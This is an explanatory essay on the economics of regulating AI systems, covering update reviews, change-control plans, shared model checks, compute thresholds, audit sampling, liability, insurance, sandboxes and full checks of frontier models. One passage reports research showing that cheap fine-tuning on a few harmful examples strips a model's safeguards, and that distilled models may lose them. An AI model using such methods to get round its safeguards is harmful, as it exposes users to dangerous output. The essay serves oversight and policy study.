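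Engineers can often trace which parts of an ordinary program a change will affect. They cannot do this reliably for a language model, because the same weights handle heartburn, Spanish and arithmetic. Even in aircraft design, where tracing is easier, a change that looks modest can go unreviewed. Boeing certified the 737 MAX as a new version of a design from the 1960s. Late in development, it roughly quadrupled the power of the software that could push the plane's nose down, but the safety analysis sent to the American regulator still gave the earlier figure.

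A regulator could require a full check when a system gets a new underlying model or a new power to act, and a quick comparison with the previous version after any other change. Physicians have already marked the previous version's answers, so they need to mark only the answers that differ. If both versions give the same rating for 1,970 of 2,000 emergencies, marking the other 30 at $20 each costs $600 instead of $40,000. This method cannot find faults that the old test cases don't expose.

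Small risks also accumulate across updates. If each monthly update has a 3% chance of introducing a serious fault that the quick comparison misses, the chance of missing at least one in a year is 1 − 0.97¹², or about 31%. Evidence carried from version to version therefore gets weaker even when every comparison finds no fault.

### Approving updates in advance

The FDA can approve some updates to an AI medical device in advance if the manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve such plans, and the FDA published final guidance for AI devices two years later.

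A plan has three parts. For a triage assistant regulated as a medical device, the vendor might say in the description of modifications that it will retrain the assistant every three months on new cases from its customers. The modification protocol would describe how the vendor collects and labels those cases, which ones it reserves for testing, what result an update must achieve and how it will tell hospitals about the update. The impact assessment would weigh the benefits and risks, including the risk that training on more cases from elderly patients makes the assistant worse at triaging children.

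If the FDA approves the plan, the vendor can release updates that follow it without a new application. The vendor does not release an update that fails the test. A change outside the plan, such as using an assistant with children when it was approved for adults, falls under the ordinary rules and may need a new application.

The saving could be large for products that change often. If an application costs $100,000, a vendor that needs one for each of four versions pays $400,000. If a plan adds $60,000 to the first application and each of the three later updates costs $10,000 to test and document, the vendor pays $190,000.

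The vendor still runs the tests and judges the results, so the plan alone does not give a hospital independent verification of each update. An outside laboratory could repeat a random sample of the tests at modest cost. The plan works best when the maker controls the change. A triage vendor can describe its own retraining but not what another company will alter in the next version of the underlying model. The vendor can promise to keep using the old version until the new one passes, though developers eventually withdraw old versions.

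### Building on a model that somebody else has checked

If 200 vendors build products on one model, a single check of that model can serve all of them. If checking the model costs $300,000 and checking what is specific to each product costs $40,000, the total is $8.3 million. It would be $68 million if every vendor also paid for its own check of the model.

The shared check can cover how much information about dangerous subjects the model can produce, how well it resists common attacks and how its developer handles incidents. It cannot show how often the triage assistant misses emergencies, because that also depends on the vendor's instructions, the nurse's notes and the hospital's patients. The vendor needs to know exactly which version the evaluator examined and which safeguards were switched on, because a report on a model with a filter for harmful requests is poor evidence about the same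 model without the filter.

Further training can invalidate part of the shared check. In 2023, Qi and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, and it began to comply with many harmful requests. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened its safeguards, though less. A triage vendor that trains a model on thousands of nurses' notes could therefore weaken its safeguards by accident, so the vendor should repeat the safety tests afterwards.

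Legal thresholds based on computing power are a poor way to identify such cases. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a business that modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a model provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. In the United States, the law firm Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or otherwise materially modify frontier models to check whether New York's law covers them. New York removed a clause that would have covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. A distilled model may not inherit the original's safeguards, so the original's test results are weak evidence of its safety.

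### When an independent repeat is worth the money

If five authorities rely on a single check that misses 20 of every 100 serious faults, all five will miss the same 20. Five separate checks may add little, because teams that use the same public tests share blind spots. If the usual methods cannot detect 15 of those 20 faults, the four extra checks will cost $1.2 million and find at most five more.

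One repeat by a team with different methods would be better value. If it detected 80% of the faults that the original check missed, four in 100 faults would remain undetected. Repeating the full check once in the five-authority example would raise the yearly cost from $725,000 to $1.025 million, still 83% below the cost of twenty full checks. The authorities could take turns commissioning the repeat and choose a team that had not seen the first report.

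Mutual recognition can also lead developers to seek the most lenient authority. European device makers can choose among certifiers, known as notified bodies. In 2014, Dutch journalists presented the netting from a bag of mandarin oranges as a surgical mesh, and certifiers they approached indicated that it could gain approval. Illinois guards against this by accepting only federal rules at least as strict as its own. But one rule may require deeper audits while another requires faster incident reports, and a state that insists on the stricter requirement on every point will accept few checks done elsewhere.

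Everyone who relied on a shared report also has to be told about any error in it. PIP had customers in dozens of countries, and AI products built on one model may be harder to trace because their makers seldom advertise which version they use. Each report could carry a version number and an expiry date, and the evaluator could keep a list of the authorities and companies using it. If the evaluator later found that its test had missed a fault, it could warn all of them the same day.

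## Choosing which systems to check, how often and how deeply

Sharing one check among several authorities lowers the cost per system, but a regulator may have hundreds of systems to oversee. If there are 500 and a full check costs $300,000, checking them all would cost $150 million. The regulator would spend $10 million if it gave 20 systems a full check, 80 a $40,000 check and the other 400 a $2,000 document review.

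This is a good bargain only if the most dangerous systems are among the 20. A dangerous system in the bottom group would get a $2,000 review that would probably miss the danger, so the regulator needs a reliable way to sort systems by risk before anyone has checked them.

### Sorting by compute, size, capability and use

Most laws on frontier models classify them by training compute, the number of computing operations used to train a model. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* gives three reasons for this approach: compute is fairly easy to measure, it tracks capability among models of the same type, and large training runs cost so much that a high threshold exempts small developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that developers can estimate compute before building a model. But it advises against using compute alone, and three hard cases show why.

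| Criterion | Small firm with a dangerous model | Large firm with a harmless model | Cheap model that catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Covered only if the training run was large | Covered if the training run was large | Missed |
| Revenue | Missed | Covered | Missed if the firm is small |
| Capability | Covered if the tests include the dangerous skill | Exempt after a test | Covered once somebody tests it |
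| Use | Covered only in sensitive uses | Exempt outside sensitive uses | Covered only in sensitive uses |

Models trained with less computing power can catch up with larger ones in several ways. A developer can train a small model on a large one's outputs, build on parts of an existing model, or let a model use more computing on each answer. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or tries repeatedly. None of the legal thresholds it reviews counts the computing done after training. Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that when California passed SB 53 in 2025, the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below the law's threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar American models.

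A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 will by 2030. Auditing each model once at $300,000 would cost $9 million for 30 models and $60 million for 200, and many of the later models would be far from the frontier by then.

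The heavier duties in the three state laws apply only to developers that exceed both the compute threshold and $500 million in revenue. Requiring both keeps the number of audits low, but exempts a start-up that trains a dangerous model before it has many customers. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a federal blueprint from an advocacy group, would replace the revenue test with a threshold of $100 million spent on training in the past year. Lowering the threshold much further could hurt small start-ups. Brundage and colleagues warn that those unable to afford even a light audit might not launch their products.

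Experts disagree about whether to select systems for checking by company or by model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, want frontier laws to cover large developers, whatever the model or use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* considers company size a poor criterion because small firms can build influential and risky models. The better choice depends on the check. Company size is a reasonable criterion for an audit of who may approve a release, because that audit concerns the whole company, but it is nearly irrelevant when testing whether a particular model helps with weapons.

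Capability is closest to what regulators care about, but measuring it requires testing the model. A regulator could use a low compute threshold to choose models for a short test, then use the results to choose which models get a full check. If a full check cost $300,000, screening 200 models at $10,000 each and fully checking the 20 most worrying would cost $8 million, compared with $60 million for fully checking all 200.

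The EU combines compute and capability in a similar way. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but the developer can try to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Officials can also designate a smaller model because of its capabilities, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*. These exceptions deal with models whose training compute is a poor guide to their danger, but each model requires a separate decision.

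Only a criterion based on use, such as the EU's list of high-risk purposes, would put the triage assistant on a regulator's list.

Any numerical threshold needs regular revision. The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold itself. In California, the Department of Technology will report every year from 2027 on whether the law's definitions are still suitable, but the legislature would have to change them.

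### How many audits keep companies honest

A regulator can audit a random sample of the companies on its list each year, rather than all of them, provided the risk of being caught makes cutting corners unprofitable.

Let *g* be the money a company saves by skipping safety work. An audit takes place with probability *a* and detects the failure with probability *d*, and the company then pays a penalty *F*. On average, skipping the work costs *a* × *d* × *F*. A company that cares only about money will do the work when

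*a* × *d* × *F* ≥ *g*,

so the regulator must audit with a probability of at least *g*/(*dF*). The table applies this to 100 companies that could each save $5 million, with audits at $300,000.

| Penalty | Chance that an audit detects the failure | Companies to audit each year | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 50% | 20 | $6 million |
| $50 million | 25% | 40 | $12 million |
| $20 million | 50% | 50 | $15 million |
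| $10 million | 50% | 100 | $30 million |
| $1 million | 50% | Even 100 would not be enough | More than $30 million, without deterring anyone |

Weak penalties and weak tests make oversight expensive. Halving the penalty or the test's detection rate doubles the number of audits needed, so a test that detects twice as many failures is worth up to twice the price.

The last row uses New York's maximum fine for a first violation, $1 million, set in New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026). Even if every company were audited perfectly, that fine would not outweigh a $5 million saving. The original RAISE Act allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster. California's legislature also cut the maximum in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million while debating the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. With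 a $10 million fine, auditing every company would have been just enough in this example.

A prosecutor might be able to count one lapse as several violations. New York sets a higher maximum penalty for later violations, so four could cost a company $10 million in total, though a court might not accept that a single decision to skip tests broke the law four times. Under the FRONTIER Act's daily penalties, a 50-day lapse could cost $50 million, and auditing one company in five would be enough to deter such a lapse.

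Auditors can detect more deficiencies by inspecting more controls in each audit. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an auditor inspects eight of a company's 20 controls and spots 80% of the deficiencies in those eight. The chance of catching a particular deficient control is 32% in one audit and 69% over three yearly audits. If software let the auditor inspect all 20 controls equally well, the chance would be 80% in the first year.

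The regulator can also audit more often where companies have more to gain. If 20 of the 100 companies could each save $10 million and the other 80 only $1 million, then with a $50 million penalty and a 50% detection rate, the regulator needs to audit 40% of the first group and 4% of the second each year. That makes about 11 audits a year, compared with 40 if it audited everyone at the higher rate.

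### When the rule breaks down

Companies respond to the audit rate they expect. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) notes that deterrence is weaker when companies underestimate the rate, so a regulator that audits one company in five should publish that figure.

The regulator also has to carry out the audits it promises. If every company complies, audits find nothing, and a regulator short of money may stop doing them. Suppose catching an offender is worth $6 million to the regulator, and an audit costs $300,000 and detects 50% of offenders. Auditing is then worthwhile only if at least 10% of companies are cutting corners. If the regulator decides afresh each year whether to audit, the share of offenders tends to settle at that 10%. Doubling the penalty does not reduce this share, because the regulator responds by auditing half as often. *AI Alignment via Incentives and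 Correction* (2026) discusses this result, which game theorists call the paradox of penalties. Halving the price of an audit would reduce the share to 5%. A law that fixes the audit rate in advance avoids the problem.

False alarms weaken deterrence too. If an audit wrongly penalises a careful company with probability *f*, the condition becomes *a* × (*d* − *f*) × *F* ≥ *g*. If *f* is 10%, the regulator in the first row of the table must audit one company in four instead of one in five, and each careful company would pay an average of $1.25 million a year in undeserved penalties. Regulators that set high penalties therefore need a good appeals process.

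Reputational damage adds to the deterrent effect of a fine. If news of a failed audit would cost a company $49 million in lost sales, a $1 million fine has the effect of a $50 million one. This helps most with well-known developers whose customers would hear about the failure.

A penalty deters only a company that can pay it and knows it is doing something wrong. The triage vendor cannot pay $50 million, and if it has never thought of testing in Spanish, no fine will make it fix that fault. Auditing such companies is therefore useful mainly for finding faults.

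### Letting companies reveal their own risk

Companies usually know more about their risks than regulators do. In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, the economist Roland Fryer considers this the basic challenge of regulation. He proposes letting each company choose between opening itself fully to a certified auditor in return for light rules, and keeping its secrets but facing strict liability, meaning it pays for the harm it causes even if nobody can prove carelessness.

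A made-up example shows how the choice reveals information. A careful company has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million of harm, and a careless one has a 10% chance. The audit costs $300,000 and has an 80% chance of exposing a careless company, which then pays a $10 million penalty.

| | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost with transparency | $0.3 million | $0.3 million + 80% × $10 million = $8.3 million |
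| Expected cost with strict liability | 1% × $50 million = $0.5 million | 10% × $50 million = $5 million |

The careful company chooses transparency and the careless one chooses liability, so the regulator can tell them apart without investigating either. But if the audit exposed only 40% of careless companies, transparency would cost the careless company $4.3 million, and it would choose transparency too. If both companies had only $2 million to lose, both would choose liability, because the careful one could expect to pay at most $20,000 and the careless one at most $200,000. The scheme also fails when a company misjudges its own risk, as a young company easily can.

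Lyons (2025) argues in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* that special penalties for using AI will discourage adoption and favour rich companies over start-ups and nonprofits. Fryer himself reports that companies he works with have dropped hiring algorithms that chose more on merit than people did, because the legal risk outweighed the benefit.

Compulsory insurance can help when companies lack the money to pay for harm. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) argue in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that in such cases, requirements imposed beforehand, such as insurance or testing, work better than damages paid after an accident. Insurers would also have a reason to charge vendors with clean audits less. If an insurer expects a 3% yearly chance of a $50 million claim from an unaudited vendor and a 1% chance from one with a clean audit, the audit lowers expected yearly claims from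 $1.5 million to $500,000. If the insurer passed on most of that $1 million saving through lower premiums, the vendor would save money even after paying $300,000 for the audit.

Insurers have long inspected other dangerous machines. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company has both insured and inspected boilers since 1866. It could learn from many boiler explosions, but AI insurers still lack a comparable record of failures. Some insurers already exclude AI, so a law that made insurance compulsory today might leave some vendors unable to buy it at any price. Compulsory insurance would probably work first for products such as triage assistants, where errors are frequent enough for insurers to measure their rate and no single error could bankrupt the insurer.

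Governments can also give audited developers an advantage in court. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting developers that opt in to private certification from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, the sponsor of SB 813. That law lost its own protection from lawsuits, and its final text, as posted on GovBuddy, makes an audit only "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm.

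That may be too little to persuade a company to buy an audit. If the company faces a $10 million claim and an audit lowers its chance of losing from 30% to 25%, the audit is worth $500,000, more than its $300,000 price. If the chance falls only to 29%, the audit is worth $100,000. An unfavourable report could also help the claimant. Giving companies more legal credit for audits would encourage more of them but could leave victims without compensation. The presumption of due care in SB 813's April 2025 amendments would have been a compromise.

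### Staged release and sandboxes

A developer can also release a system to a few users first and see how it performs. Such a trial is called a regulatory sandbox when a regulator supervises it. Trials can replace some advance testing, because real users supply the unusual cases that testers would otherwise have to invent.

Guerreiro and colleagues model when a regulator should insist on a trial. In their model, *N* households could use an AI system, and each user gains *u*. The expected harm to the user is *I*, and the expected harm that one person's use causes to each household is *E*. The developer also suffers from the harm, with a weight of χ. The regulator should allow full release at once if

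*u* − *I* ≥ (*N* + χ)*E*.

The rule compares a user's net gain with the total harm that person's use does to everyone. If a user gains $100 but causes $150 of harm to others, the regulator should require a trial, whereas a developer that bears only $5 of the harm would release the system immediately. After the trial, the regulator applies the same rule to the updated estimates and either allows full release or has the developer withdraw the system.

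The trial should be no larger than the information justifies. In the model, a trial with μ users produces useful information with probability (μ/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that guarantees it and α is below 1. If κ is 10,000 and α is 0.5, a trial with 625 users has a 25% chance of producing useful information. Raising that chance to 50% requires 2,500 users, which exposes four times as many people to the risk.

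Guerreiro and colleagues also explain why making developers pay for harm is not enough. If society puts the chance of a $1 billion accident at 1% and the developer sincerely puts it at 0.1%, the developer expects to pay $1 million instead of $10 million and takes too much risk. A limit on the number of users works regardless of what the developer believes.

The conclusion depends on the model's assumptions. In an earlier version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that testing or approval alone was not enough, and favoured combining mandatory testing with liability when tests were cheap. The 2026 model leaves out the fixed costs of running a trial and assumes that the regulator's estimates of harm are the right ones to use. It supports using trials to limit harm while learning, but does not estimate how much they save.

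Developers sometimes stage a release without being told to. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos model through Project Glasswing, which Guerreiro and colleagues cite as an example of the trials they model. In June the company released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, according to its announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

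Financial regulators have the longest experience with sandboxes. More than 50 have followed the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which introduced the idea in 2015. The authority reported that about 90% of the firms in its first group continued towards a wider launch. Cornelli and colleagues later found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the British sandbox. These results show that sandboxes help young firms reach the market, but not whether they catch dangerous products.

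Driverless cars provide a better test of whether a regulator can withdraw permission. California issues permits in stages, and in August 2023 it let the company Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. In October, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. But Cruise later admitted sending federal investigators a report that left out the dragging, which shows why a regulator that relies on a trial needs its own access to the data.

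The EU's AI Act provides for national AI sandboxes. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines but must still compensate anyone it harms. Authorities should also take its sandbox results into account in a later conformity assessment, which could save the company from repeating some tests. For the triage assistant, a sandbox might be three hospitals where a nurse confirms every rating. The hospitals together see 12,000 emergencies a year, so they would find common faults quickly but could easily miss one that affects 1 patient in 20,000.

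### Dangers too great for sampling

The main objection to all these ways of saving money is that they may not prevent rare catastrophes. A regulator that audits one frontier model in five leaves the other four unchecked, and a fine after a catastrophe cannot undo it. The threat of a fine also doesn't prevent a catastrophe if the developer doesn't know about the danger.

The usual recommendation is to check only a sample of the systems that pose ordinary risks, but every system that poses the gravest risks, before release. A rough example supports this. Suppose developers release ten frontier models a year, each with a 1% chance of a hidden fault that would cause $10 billion of harm, and a $1 million check detects half of such faults. Checking two models costs $2 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm. Checking the other eight costs $8 million more and prevents another $400 million.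 For a product whose worst fault would cause $1 million of harm, the same check would prevent only $5,000 of expected harm, so sampling makes more sense.

Full checks are affordable partly because there are so few systems to check. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) observes that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. ARI proposes that the government examine every covered developer, including models it uses only internally, because dangerous capabilities can appear there before public release. Officials could halt a dangerous model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it.

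The United States already has some control over new models before release, though its terms are unclear. According to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a June 2026 executive order lets developers volunteer a new model for up to 30 days of government review before they share it with trusted partners, and a classified benchmarking process determines which models qualify. In August, ARI wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. Secret criteria make checks needlessly expensive because developers cannot run the relevant tests or fix problems before the review begins.

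Even a full check misses some faults, including half of the dangerous ones in the example above, so a staged release after the check is still worthwhile. But a developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights for anyone to download. Guerreiro and colleagues find that when a release is irreversible, the regulator has only one decision to make, which is to allow it if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm and forbid it otherwise. A thorough check before release is most valuable in that case, because the regulator cannot correct a mistake afterwards.
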